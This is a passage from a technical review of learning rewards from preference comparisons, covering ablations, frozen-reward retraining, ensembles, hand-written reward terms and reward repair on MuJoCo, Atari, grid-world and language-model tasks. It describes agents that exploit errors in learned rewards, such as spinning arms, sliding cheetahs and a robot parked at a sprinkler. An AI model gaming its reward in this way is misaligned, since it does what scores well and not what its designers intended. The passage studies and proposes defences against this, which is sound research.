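Christiano and colleagues tested several choices about how to fit the reward model on their MuJoCo tasks by removing or replacing one part of the procedure at a time. They ran each variant five times with 700 synthetic labels.

Their standard procedure held back a fraction $1/e$ of the labels, about 37%, for validation. It penalised large weights and adjusted the penalty to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A lower ratio would suggest that the penalty was too strong, and a higher one that the model was overfitting. One variant dropped this penalty and kept only dropout, which switches off random units during training. They drew no conclusion about that variant in their discussion. The adjustment controls only how well the model predicts comparisons like those it has seen, and Tien and colleagues' models failed even though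 they predicted such comparisons well.

Comparing single time steps gave much worse results than comparing 1.5-second segments, and matching the standard results would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips gave more information per label but less per frame. Human labellers needed some time to understand even a very short clip, while for longer clips the time grew roughly in proportion to length. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips for which that proportion held.

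Longer segments make errors harder to diagnose because each label covers more steps. A comparison of two 50-step Reacher episodes gives the model one bit about 100 states, which leaves more ways to assign credit to the wrong input than a comparison of shorter segments would. Nobody seems to have tested whether shorter segments would have prevented the spinning.

The third variant fitted the reward model to scores instead of comparisons, and did much worse on the control tasks. It minimised the squared error in predicting each segment's true total reward, so it was sensitive to the varying scale of the rewards. If early HalfCheetah segments score 5 points and later ones 200, a 10% error adds 0.25 to the loss for an early segment and 400 for a later one, so the later, faster segments dominate the fit. Under a comparison loss, a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin contributes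 almost nothing. On Atari games, where the rewards were clipped to a fixed range, neither method was consistently better.

### How far the Reacher result generalises

There seems to be no direct replication of the experiments by Tien and colleagues, which used only three seeds per setting. Tien and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight penalty on the medium dataset and reused them for the others, which could have put the largest dataset at a disadvantage. They also found that held-out accuracy was a poor guide to policy performance. By contrast, in the control experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025), which train reward models on the strength of each preference as well as its direction, more accurate models generally trained better policies, although the experiments were small and the differences were often within the margin of error.

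The training episodes came from an expert with random actions mixed in, so they contain few organised mistakes such as a fast, deliberate spin. Tien and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on Reacher by using episodes from different stages of an agent's training instead. The results were similar or worse, so the random actions are probably not the whole explanation.

Reward learning failed on Reacher here, but Christiano and colleagues nearly matched the true reward on the same task with 700 labels, about one seventy-fifth as many. They collected labels throughout training, compared short segments, averaged three reward networks and used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm. They also removed the torque penalty from the true reward, and that penalty accounts for more than half of the −42.7. Continued labelling is the obvious possible explanation, although Tien and colleagues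 still saw misidentification when they added comparisons from the trained policy, and a KL penalty made their results worse. No published experiment has tested these differences one at a time on Reacher, so it is not known which of them prevents the spinning.

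## When comparisons are collected, and retraining on a frozen reward

Collecting comparisons throughout training can correct a reward model's errors, because an agent that exploits an error also produces the behaviour that reveals it. The finished model may still depend on the agent that trained alongside it, and a new agent trained on the same model can do much worse.

### How new comparisons correct an exploit

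In the HalfCheetah example, the reward model gives sliding 11 points per step and running 10, when their true rewards are 1 and 10. While sliding makes up 0.1% of the segments, only about four in 2,000 random pairs include it. Reinforcement learning then makes sliding more common. Once it makes up 30% of the recent segments and running the rest, 42% of random pairs compare the two. A batch of 40 new comparisons then contains about 17 such pairs, and the correct label for each contradicts the model's ranking.

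These pairs also strongly affect the fit. The model scores sliding 50 points higher than running over a 50-step segment, so the Bradley–Terry loss on one pair is about 50, compared with 0.69 for a pair with equal scores. Gradient descent lowers the score for sliding until running scores higher, and the policy no longer gains by sliding.

The correction can fail if the exploit is too rare for random sampling to pick up, if a labeller cannot see it in a clip, or if the reward model's inputs do not distinguish it from good behaviour. Assuming that labellers answer at random 10% of the time also slows the correction. If the model is wrong by 5 points over a segment, the gradient from a correct label is only about a ninth of what it would be without that assumption. At 50 points the gradient is almost zero, because the label can be explained as a random answer.

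Exploits that appear late in training also get fewer labels. On the robot tasks, after the initial batch, Christiano and colleagues scheduled as many labels for the first two million frames as for the next four million. On Atari games, they also fitted the reward model to only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones had enough weight. This helps with the current policy's behaviour but discards evidence about earlier behaviour.

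Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, appear to have observed this correction. When labelling continued during training, the game score sometimes fell while the learned reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but the drop was temporary. They compare the process to adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs chosen to fool it.

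### Updating stored rewards

A corrected reward model does not help an agent that keeps learning from old rewards. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC store past transitions in a replay buffer and reuse them many times. Suppose the buffer holds sliding transitions with the old reward of 11, and the refitted model gives them 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, endless sliding should be worth 100 and running 1,000, but the stored rewards still make sliding worth 1,100.

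PEBBLE, a preference-learning method that Lee, Smith and Abbeel published in 2021, keeps stored rewards up to date by recomputing the reward of every transition in the buffer after each update of the reward model. This is called relabelling. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same method so that all stored rewards come from one model. Ibarz and colleagues stored transitions without rewards and computed the reward whenever the agent reused a transition. In either case, the agent learned its value estimates from the old rewards, so they need further training to reflect the new ones.

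Christiano and colleagues avoided the replay problem on the robot tasks by using TRPO, which learns from fresh data. They chose policy-gradient methods because these cope well with a changing reward. But TRPO's limit on each update can leave the agent exploring too little when the reward changes, so they tuned a bonus for varied actions, the only reinforcement-learning setting they adjusted.

### Collecting every comparison at the start

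Christiano and colleagues tested whether continued labelling matters by running another variant of their procedure that gathered comparisons only at the beginning of training. They describe its results as poor and conclude that feedback has to be collected during reinforcement learning, not in one batch beforehand.

Their explanation is that the policy's state-action distribution changes during training, so a reward model fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. For example, an untrained HalfCheetah mostly flails. Comparisons of this behaviour may show that moving forward is better than moving backward, but they include no fast gaits, so the learned reward at high speed is an extrapolation.

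The best-known example from this test comes from Pong, an Atari game. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. This illustrates a partly learned reward, but it isn't evidence about the robots, which had different inputs and a different reinforcement-learning algorithm. The only evidence for the MuJoCo tasks is learning curves, with no numerical results or descriptions of the robots' behaviour.

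The variant also changes two things at once, by stopping labelling early and restricting the data to the agent's early behaviour. The advance dataset that Tien and colleagues used, by contrast, included expert episodes but few organised mistakes. A dataset collected in advance can therefore leave out good behaviour, exploits, or both. The 2017 result does not show how well a varied one would have done.

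### Adding episodes from the trained policy

If missing exploits caused the failures in the main experiments by Tien and colleagues, adding the trained policy's own behaviour should have helped. They tested this in an appendix:

1. They fitted a reward model to the original episodes and trained a policy on it.
2. They recorded ten episodes of that policy and labelled every pair of a new episode with an original one, as well as every pair of new episodes.
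3. They added these comparisons to the dataset, then trained the existing reward model for 10 more epochs and the existing policy for 100 more iterations.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 fifty times.

The reward model still predicted comparisons very well, and the policy's true return and success rate stayed poor.

This is the strongest evidence that continued labelling is not a sure remedy, because the procedure produces many labels. Starting from 120 episodes, for instance, each round would add 1,245 comparisons, so fifty rounds would add 62,250 to the original 7,140. A shortage of comparisons about the policy's behaviour is therefore an unlikely cause.

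Another possible cause is that 100 iterations per round were too few for the policy to unlearn a bad habit it had learned before the first correction. Christiano and colleagues started correcting the reward model while the policy was still nearly untrained. Low test error with a low true return also doesn't show whether the corrected reward was still wrong or the policy had failed to optimise it. Training a new policy on the final reward model would have helped to distinguish these two possibilities.

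### Why a good sampler does not prove a good reward

The sampler is the policy that trains alongside the reward model. A relearner is a new policy that trains from scratch on the final, frozen reward model. The sampler learns from a series of reward models, a new one after each refit, whereas the relearner learns only from the last.

Suppose a HalfCheetah can behave in four ways, with these rewards per step:

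| Behaviour | True reward | Early reward model | Finished reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flailing in place | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sliding on its back | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Slow running | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Fast running | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Under the early model, the sampler goes from flailing to slow running and then to fast running. Later comparisons mostly involve fast running, and refitting lets the scores for other behaviours drift. This doesn't affect the sampler, because the finished model still gives fast running the highest reward. But a relearner starts out flailing, and the finished model gives sliding a higher reward than slow running. If the relearner can get from sliding to fast running only through slow running, its reward has to fall before it can rise, so it may never stop sliding.

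In this example the finished model ranks the best behaviour first, but it still caused the relearner's failure by making the route to that behaviour unattractive. Comparing the two policies' learned returns would instead suggest an optimisation failure, because the relearner missed a policy with a higher score. The finished model could also contain an exploit that scores higher than fast running and that the sampler never found. If the relearner found it, its learned return would exceed the sampler's, and its failure would be ordinary over-optimisation.

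Imitation learning provides an extreme case. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's behaviour from the agent's, and rewards the agent for behaviour that the classifier labels as the expert's. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) points out that if the agent imitates the expert perfectly, the best classifier outputs 0.5 for every state and action. The reward is then the same everywhere, so a new agent trained on the frozen classifier would learn nothing from it, even though the original agent matched the expert.

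### Early tests on Atari

Ibarz and colleagues ran an early frozen-reward test on nine Atari games. Their agents learned from human demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest during training. For each game, they took the reward model from the most successful run with synthetic labels, froze it, and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps.

When Ibarz and colleagues trained a new agent on a finished, frozen reward model, it did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, even though the reward model was accurate from the first step. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye* it did much worse, as its return under the learned reward rose dramatically while its game score collapsed. The researchers found persistent exploitation of the reward model only when they had frozen it.

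The plots of both returns are clear evidence of over-optimisation. The failures are more striking because choosing the most successful run should have favoured the frozen model. However, the test used only one reward model per game and appears only briefly in a longer paper. All three failures occurred in games where exploration is difficult, and the reward model's input was the screen image.

### The HalfCheetah experiment

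McKinney and colleagues ran a fuller study on a robot task, the seals version of HalfCheetah, which rules out missing inputs as a cause of failure. The reward network had two layers of 256 units, and both the sampler and the relearners used SAC with the same settings.

Each run collected 2,000 synthetic comparisons of 50-step segments in 50 equal rounds. McKinney and colleagues chose the pairs at random and relabelled the replay buffer after every round. They drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, so the better segment did not always win. With 50-step segments, this adds little noise unless the two segments have similar total rewards. A speed difference of 0.1 metres per second adds up to 5 points, which gives the faster segment a 99.3% chance of winning.

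The experiment varied the sampler's budget, its total number of simulator steps, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. A larger budget therefore meant more reinforcement learning between rounds of labelling. For each budget they produced ten reward models and trained five relearners on each, making 50 relearners in all. These are the smallest and largest of the budgets they discuss:

| | 1 million steps | 8 million steps |
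|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Sampler steps per round | 20,000 | 160,000 |
| Largest possible share of steps in labelled segments | 20% | 2.5% |
| Sampler's true return | lower | higher |
| Relearners' true return | higher | lower |

A larger budget improved the sampler but made the relearners worse. An experimenter who evaluated only the sampler would have chosen the largest budget, which produced the reward models that worked worst for training new agents.

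The 50 relearners at each budget share ten reward models, so the effective sample size for conclusions about reward models is closer to ten than to 50. McKinney and colleagues judged the relearners by their true return, which shows that the reward models trained poor policies but not why. The relearners may have found exploits with a high learned return, which would be over-optimisation, or they may have received too little guidance to learn anything. Scoring each sampler and its relearners with the same frozen model would help distinguish these explanations.

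### Too many comparisons of good running

McKinney and colleagues found that, in example runs, the compared segments were concentrated at high true rewards when the budget was 8 million steps, but spread more evenly from low to high when it was 1 million.

They hypothesise that the reward model overfits to good running when nearly all comparisons show it. The model then has few examples of the transition from bad behaviour to good, so it poorly guides a relearner, which starts with bad behaviour. Suppose a sampler needs 500,000 steps to learn to run, and comparisons are collected in 50 rounds. With a budget of 1 million steps, 25 rounds fall within that learning period and supply 1,000 comparisons. With 8 million steps, only about three rounds do, supplying about 120 comparisons.

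The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The budget also affects how far the sampler moves between refits and how similar the compared segments are. When a good sampler produces both segments, their returns may differ by only a point, in which case the label is wrong 27% of the time. Late labels could therefore be noisier as well as less varied. Mixing more early segments into the comparisons from an 8-million-step run, with the total number of comparisons held fixed, would separate these explanations.

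The effect also did not appear in a 10-by-10 grid world where the agent starts in the lower left corner and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the lower right one. Samplers and relearners both improved as the budget grew and then levelled off, with the relearners slightly better than their samplers. After 400,000 steps the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards began to grow, but the relearners did not get significantly worse.

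McKinney and colleagues suggest that, in a task this simple, either the sampler finds the best policy for the learned reward in every round and the relearner matches it, or the sampler explores too little and reward learning fails altogether.

The method of relearning may matter as well. In the grid world, the experimenters calculated a near-optimal policy directly from the finished reward, so the relearner did not have to learn by trial and error. A reward that is highest in the right place but gives poor guidance along the way, like the one in the four-behaviour example, would do no harm there, but it could ruin a relearner on HalfCheetah. The contrast fits the idea that poor guidance was part of the problem, though misplaced high rewards can also make a direct calculation fail, as they did in a second grid world until the experimenters averaged five reward networks.

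Replay relabelling did not prevent the HalfCheetah failures. It makes the sampler relearn from old transitions under the new reward, but only from those still in the buffer. If the buffer holds a million transitions, a common size, it will have dropped the early flailing long before the end of an 8-million-step run, so the sampler's task is not quite the same as a relearner's.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

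If a lack of variety in the comparisons is the problem, a better choice of pairs might help. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, had each of their three reward networks predict the winner, and sent the labeller the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They call this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than random selection. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from it on Atari and went back to random pairs.

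Disagreement between the reward networks is an imperfect guide to which pairs of segments to label, because networks fitted to the same labels can share an error. If all three wrongly reward a fast-spinning Reacher arm, they agree on the wrong answer when a pair includes one, and the pair looks uninformative. They may also disagree about two nearly identical segments, where the label hardly matters.

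*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared selecting behaviours by disagreement with deliberately selecting a spread from bad to good. In its example, a robot learning to walk learns to stand still if the comparisons show only that standing is better than lying down. The robot also needs less obvious comparisons, such as crawling forward against lying still.

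In simulations with an imperfect labeller, they tested three ways of choosing comparisons. Two of these compared groups of clips, so that one judgement produced several preference pairs. The table shows the average true return of five policies on the four robot tasks:

| Task | Single pairs, most disagreement | Groups, most disagreement | Groups, spread from low to high return |
|---|---|---|---|
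| Hopper | 1,221 | 1,754 | 2,053 |
| HalfCheetah | 579 | 1,372 | 1,269 |
| Walker | 92 | 118 | 603 |
| Reacher | −280 | −239 | −202 |

Part of the improvement came from having more data. Across the study's six tasks, single pairs yielded 400 preferences on average, spread-out groups 690, and groups chosen by disagreement 1,209. When Kompatscher and colleagues fixed the number of preferences, groups chosen by disagreement did worse than single pairs. Spread-out groups still had the highest average, but their lead over single pairs was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Results also varied widely between runs. On HalfCheetah, the standard deviation for spread-out groups was 1,583, larger than their average.

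The simulated labeller used the true return both to choose which groups to compare and to label the comparisons, whereas a person would have to judge the range of behaviour by eye. These results are consistent with McKinney and colleagues' hypothesis, but they come from samplers, so they do not show whether spreading the comparisons would have prevented the relearners from failing.

### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

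Researchers who infer rewards from demonstrations have tested retraining too, sometimes under harder conditions. Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that would still work after the environment changed. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), also trains a classifier to distinguish the expert from the agent, but builds the classifier around a function with two parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

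The terms with $h$ have the form of potential shaping, so they can absorb the shaping in the learned reward and leave $g$ as the part to reuse. In the version intended for transfer, $g$ depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues prove that this $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward also depends only on the state, and the dynamics meet a technical condition.

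Removing the shaping matters because a learned reward can depend on the old dynamics. For example, it may be high for a certain torque because that torque used to bring the robot upright. If a leg stops working, the same torque may tip the robot over and still get a high reward, whereas a reward for being upright would remain correct.

Fu and colleagues report that policies trained on AIRL's state-only rewards were optimal or near-optimal in environments with changed dynamics, where methods that ignored shaping failed. Their theorem does not strictly cover the standard HalfCheetah reward, because that reward includes a control cost that depends on the action.

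McKinney and colleagues also cite f-IRL, a 2020 method that adjusts the reward to bring the agent's distribution of states closer to the expert's. According to their summary, its relearners matched the expert, so relearning failures are not inevitable with learned rewards. But these methods start from demonstrations of the task done well, which preference learning does not require, so their success may not carry over to preference learning.

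### If only the sampler will be used

McKinney and colleagues accept that relearning failures do not matter to someone who needs only one working robot, provided the policy only has to work passably well in the exact training environment. That person can keep the sampler and throw the reward model away. But they argue that such a procedure learns a policy from preferences, using the reward model merely as an aid, and does not learn a reward function in the sense of something that captures the task.

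A high true return is good evidence about the sampler, whatever the state of the reward model. But it is only weak evidence of how well the reward model would work if someone reused it, for example to train a larger network, switch to a better algorithm, or adapt to a changed robot.

The original sampler also faces a frozen reward if it keeps training after labelling stops. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), agents continued to train on rewards learned from human feedback for another 15 minutes on a bowling game and 50 minutes on two other tasks. The best version of the method outperformed hand-designed rewards on the more complex tasks, so freezing the reward doesn't always cause a collapse. But those agents had already trained during labelling, a head start that a relearner lacks.

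Other recent tests are also either easier than relearning from scratch on a preference model or outside MuJoCo. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, new policies mostly did well on the repaired hand-written rewards. The main method that Opryshko and colleagues propose discards experience likely to lead to reward hacking. On modified versions of Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah, it performed about as well as training on the true reward. However, the method kept updating its reward model while the policy trained, and that model learned from numerical rewards instead of comparisons. The policies also began with pretrained weights and a filled replay buffer. The result therefore does not show whether a newly initialised policy could learn from a frozen preference model on the same tasks.

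## Ensembles and hand-written reward terms

A reward model's score for unfamiliar behaviour depends partly on chance, for example through the network's random initial weights. An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models fitted to the same task, which reduces the effect of chance. A hand-written reward term gives the agent a sensible reward where the comparisons provide no information.

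### Building an ensemble

Christiano and colleagues built their ensemble of three networks as follows:

1. For each network, draw comparisons at random from the dataset, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. This is called bootstrapping.
2. Fit each network to its own sample.
3. Normalise each network's output separately.
4. Average the normalised outputs to get the reward for each state and action.

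A bootstrapped sample leaves out about 37% of the original comparisons and repeats some of the others. Suppose only one comparison in the dataset shows that sliding is bad. In an ensemble of five, there is a 99% chance that at least one sample includes it but only a 10% chance that all five do. The models will therefore usually disagree about sliding, which is a useful sign that there is little data on it.

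Normalisation matters because comparisons of equal-length segments do not determine a reward's scale or offset. A model with ten times the scale of the others would dominate the average. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum over an ensemble of language models, after subtracting from each model's reward an average over responses to the same prompt. Without this common zero point, the model with the lowest offset would nearly always supply the minimum.

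Averaging is one of three common ways to combine $k$ models. The other two are pessimistic, because they lower the score of behaviour on which the models disagree:

$$\bar r=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\hat r_i,\qquad r_{\min}=\min_i\hat r_i,\qquad r_\lambda=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k(\hat r_i-\bar r)^2$$

The last formula subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance between the models. Here is how the three would score some HalfCheetah behaviours with five models and $\lambda=0.5$:

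| Behaviour | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar running | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sliding, one model wrong | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.7 |
| Sliding, one model very wrong | 0, 0, 0, 0, 12 | 2.4 | 0 | −9.1 |
| Sliding, all five wrong | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Faster running, one model too low | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

If one model gives sliding a score of 6, averaging is enough to keep it below running. If that model gives it 12, only the pessimistic scores do. If all five models make the same error, no way of combining them helps. The last row shows a drawback of pessimism, since both pessimistic scores reject a gait that really is better.

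An ensemble works best when its members' errors are independent. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good behaviours with random errors, the behaviour with the highest learned reward had an expected error of 3.2. With five independent models, averaging cuts this to 1.4 and taking the minimum cuts it to about 0.8. If the errors of every pair of models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging only cuts the expected error to 2.5.

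Models fitted to the same comparisons often share errors. In the Feeding task, hardly any training episodes had the spoon behind the patient's head, and resampling cannot add new ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a similar failure in a small grid world where a robot has to water every tomato. In many of the comparisons, the better episode visited more tomato cells. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned reward was positive whenever the robot entered a tomato cell, even if it had already watered that tomato, so the policy stayed at a single tomato. This baseline already used a reward ensemble, but its members presumably all learned the same rule because the comparisons contained little evidence against it.

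### Two rooms and five models

McKinney and colleagues compared a single reward network with the average of five in a grid world of 20 by 20 cells. A wall with a gap two cells wide separates an inside room from an outside one, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. Each run collected 2,500 synthetic comparisons of 30-step segments while the sampler trained for 500,000 steps. They ran the experiment over 20 seeds, with no pessimism in either case.

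With one network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and ended with a return near zero. With five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network as with five.

The samplers spent most of their time inside, so the comparisons included little data from the outside room. A single network sometimes gave an outside cell a higher reward than any inside cell, and the relearner's policy then went there. Averaging the five networks' rewards lowered these false peaks because the networks rarely had them in the same place.

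This grid world is probably a favourable case for ensembles. The reward network received each cell as a separate input, so the weights for a cell that appeared in no comparison kept their random starting values. Errors in such cells are therefore largely independent between networks. On a robot task, the inputs are continuous and the networks extrapolate from the same data, so they are more likely to share an error. McKinney and colleagues used a single network in their HalfCheetah relearning study, so they did not test whether an ensemble would have prevented the failures. They also caution that what helps in small experiments may not help in larger ones.

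### The ensemble test on MuJoCo

Christiano and colleagues report that the ensemble helped in early experiments. They later tested it on the MuJoCo tasks by training a variant with only one reward network. That variant also picked pairs at random, because the standard method relies on disagreement between networks. Comparing it with the standard procedure therefore mixes the effect of averaging with the effect of choosing pairs. The fair comparison is with another variant that kept the three networks but picked pairs at random.

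They published learning curves for both variants but drew no conclusion about the ensemble in their discussion. The curves show only samplers, which kept receiving new labels. If ensembles mainly help relearners, as in the two-room experiment, the benefit could be absent from these curves.

### Pessimism in language models

The best-known evidence for pessimistic ensembles comes from language models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used the set-up of Gao and colleagues, in which a larger "gold" reward model serves as the true reward. They fitted five smaller reward models and compared the three ways of combining them. In some experiments they deliberately made 25% of the labels wrong.

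With best-of-n sampling, all three ensemble methods scored higher than the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones. Neither pessimistic method over-optimised, even at 12,500 responses per prompt, but plain averaging did when the labels were noisy.

Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning with PPO. A pessimistic ensemble reduced it but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which did not notably reduce performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, twenty times as large, and this lowered the final score.

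The five reward models were trained on the same comparisons, because training on less data gave worse models. They differed only in random seed, which changed the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data, but this was enough to produce useful disagreement between their predictions.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a design that needs less compute, in which three output layers share one large network. This design achieved about the same gold score as three separate models. The reduction in compute matters little in MuJoCo, where a reward network may have only 10,000 weights.

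These results may not carry over to robots. One reason is that a language model receives one score for a whole response, while a robot receives a reward at every step. Suppose one reward model gives 4 points for each of the first 500 steps of an episode and 0 for each of the last 500, and a second model does the reverse. Both give the episode a return of 2,000. Taking the minimum at every step gives a return of 0, which is far more pessimistic than either model. If the episode ends when the robot falls, scores this low could also make falling the best option.

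### Penalising or rewarding disagreement

A direct test of pessimistic reward ensembles on a MuJoCo task is hard to find, although one may exist. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, but its method learns offline from numerical rewards, and its ensemble predicts the robot's next state. Disagreement in that ensemble therefore reflects uncertainty about the physics, not about which behaviour is better.

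Some preference-learning methods reward disagreement instead of penalising it. Liang and colleagues proposed such a bonus in 2022 to make the agent explore states where the reward estimate is uncertain. The bonus is suitable while labelling continues, because new comparisons can correct the score of an uncertain state. A penalty is more suitable once the reward model is frozen, when a bonus would only encourage the agent to exploit the model's errors.

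*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* included this bonus in a baseline and gradually reduced it to zero by halfway through labelling. The study's method, which starts from a hand-written reward, did better than this baseline early in training on three of the four tasks and about equally well on the fourth, a traffic simulation. The researchers suspect that exploring uncertain states teaches little when most of them are bad. In their insulin-dosing task, for example, many unfamiliar treatments harm the patient.

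### Learning a correction to a hand-written reward

An ensemble cannot supply information that is missing from all of its members' data, but a person often can. Someone who cannot write a complete reward for walking can still write "stay upright". The reward model then only has to learn a correction $g$ to the hand-written reward $r_0$:

$$\hat r(s,a)=r_0(s,a)+g(s,a)$$

Where the comparisons provide no information and the learned correction stays small, the hand-written reward $r_0$ mostly determines the total reward. In Reacher, a hand-written penalty for distance from the target would apply however fast the arm was spinning. The correction could still reward speed, but limiting its size would limit how much reward the agent could wrongly gain by spinning.

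*Residual Reward Models* limits the correction to between −1 and 1 at every step. The correction is an ensemble of three networks, each of which takes $r_0(s,a)$ as an extra input. The method otherwise follows PEBBLE, including the relabelling of stored rewards, but omits PEBBLE's exploration period before the first labels.

Two of the experiments use walking tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with 500 synthetic comparisons for a two-legged walker and 1,000 for a four-legged robot. The hand-written term is 0 when the torso is upright and −1 when it is upside down, so the robot must learn to move forward entirely from the comparisons. The paper reports that this approach beat PEBBLE on both tasks. The results average the middle half of ten runs, which makes them less sensitive to unlucky seeds but leaves out the occasional run that fails badly.

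The researchers also asked GPT-5 to write $r_0$. For the two-legged walker, it produced a weighted sum of scores for speed, posture and height. A walker that stands still at the right height gets half the maximum. The true reward multiplies posture by a speed term, so standing still gets only a sixth. Going from rest to 0.25 metres per second also adds only about 0.01, because the speed score is almost flat near zero. The correction therefore had to overcome an incentive to stand still, and learning was slower than with the simple upright term.

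Errors in $r_0$ do not always do this much harm. On a simulated button-pressing task, the method still reached a 100% success rate when the researchers reversed the sign of the hand-written term. Because $r_0$ is also an input to the correction, the networks can learn that low values of it are good. On a door-unlocking task, though, the method learned more slowly with the reversed term than PEBBLE did.

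A good hand-written term also helped when some labels were wrong. With 10% of the labels wrong on the button task, the success rate was 98.8% with the term and 16.0% with the standard preference method. With 15% wrong, the rates fell to 46.0% and 2.3%.

Keeping $r_0$ fixed seems to matter. Another test on the button task started with a reward network learned from demonstrations. Fine-tuning that network on comparisons gave a success rate of about 20%, while leaving it unchanged and learning a separate correction gave 100%. The fine-tuned network stopped learning because its gradients fell almost to zero when training switched to the preference loss.

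The researchers then trained policies for a Franka Panda arm in PyBullet, a physics simulator other than MuJoCo, and ran them on the real robot without further training. The hand-written term was the negative distance between gripper and object. These are the success rates on the physical arm:

| Task and method | 400,000 training steps | 600,000 steps | 800,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, PEBBLE | 40.0% | 50.0% | 90.0% |
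| Push, with hand-written term | 41.6% | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| Pick-and-Reach, PEBBLE | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pick-and-Reach, with hand-written term | 0% | 85.0% | 95.0% |

The advantage on Pick-and-Reach is too large to be due to chance in the evaluation. The paper says each figure averages 100 trials, but 100 trials cannot produce a result of 41.6%, so the actual number of trials may have been smaller.

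These experiments show that a hand-written reward term can make learning faster and more reliable. They are weaker evidence about over-optimisation, because they evaluate only samplers.

### Repairing a reward that already fails

A hand-written reward can itself be the source of the exploit. Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, starts from such a reward and uses comparisons to correct it:

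1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record episodes from that policy and from a separate reference policy, such as an imitation of a few human demonstrations.
3. Label every pair that contains one episode from each policy.
4. Refit the correction to all the labels collected so far, then return to step 1.

Suppose the hand-written reward gives sliding 11 points per step and running 10, and a comparison shows that running is better. The preference loss falls if the correction lowers the score for sliding or raises the score for running. The method prefers to lower the score for sliding, because people who write rewards often overlook ways to exploit them. Write $g(\tau)$ for the total correction over an episode $\tau$. The loss is

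$$\text{loss}_{\text{pref}}(r_0+g)+\frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\big]+\frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2$$

$D^+$ contains the pairs that the original reward ranks correctly, and $D^-$ contains the rest. The second term discourages any correction on pairs in $D^+$, and the third discourages raising the score of the better episode on pairs in $D^-$. Both weights shrink as $D^+$ grows, so enough evidence can still outweigh these two terms.

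The experiments used four environments: pandemic lockdown policy, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and the tomato grid world. None is a MuJoCo task, and all labels were synthetic. The method matched or beat every alternative within the labelling budgets. With nine runs per method, its lead over each alternative was statistically significant at some point in training in every environment except traffic.

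The tomato grid world shows why the reference policy matters. Its hand-written reward also gives the robot credit for standing at a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. The researchers tried the approach from *Residual Reward Models* there, comparing only episodes from the current policy. In all of those episodes the robot went to the sprinkler, and the main difference was how many tomatoes it passed on the way. The correction raised the reward along that route, so the robot kept taking it and never explored the rest of the grid. Comparisons with the reference policy included episodes in which the robot did not go to the sprinkler, so they could reveal the exploit.

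The reference policy does not have to be good. A randomly initialised one worked almost as well, probably because it visited different states. But the hand-written reward has to contain some useful information. With a random neural network in its place, the method did not find a near-optimal policy in the grid world.

A theorem in the paper guarantees that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The theorem assumes error-free labels based on how far each episode falls short of optimal behaviour, but the experiments used noisy labels based on return. The guarantee is also modest, since the reference policy may be poor. If the trained policy beats the reference policy, comparing the two gives no reason to change the reward, even when a third behaviour would be better than both.

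Unlike the residual-reward experiments, this study included a retraining test. The researchers froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies on them from scratch, with three seeds each. The new policies were near-optimal in the traffic, pandemic and insulin environments. In the traffic and pandemic environments, training them for longer than the policies used during repair gave the same or better results.

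In the insulin task, however, much longer training made the true return fall. The published curves do not show whether the learned return was still rising, but over-optimisation is the most likely explanation. Longer training can find behaviour that no policy tried during the repair, so no comparison covered it. The researchers recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as the policies used to repair the reward.

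## Limiting how far the policy is optimised

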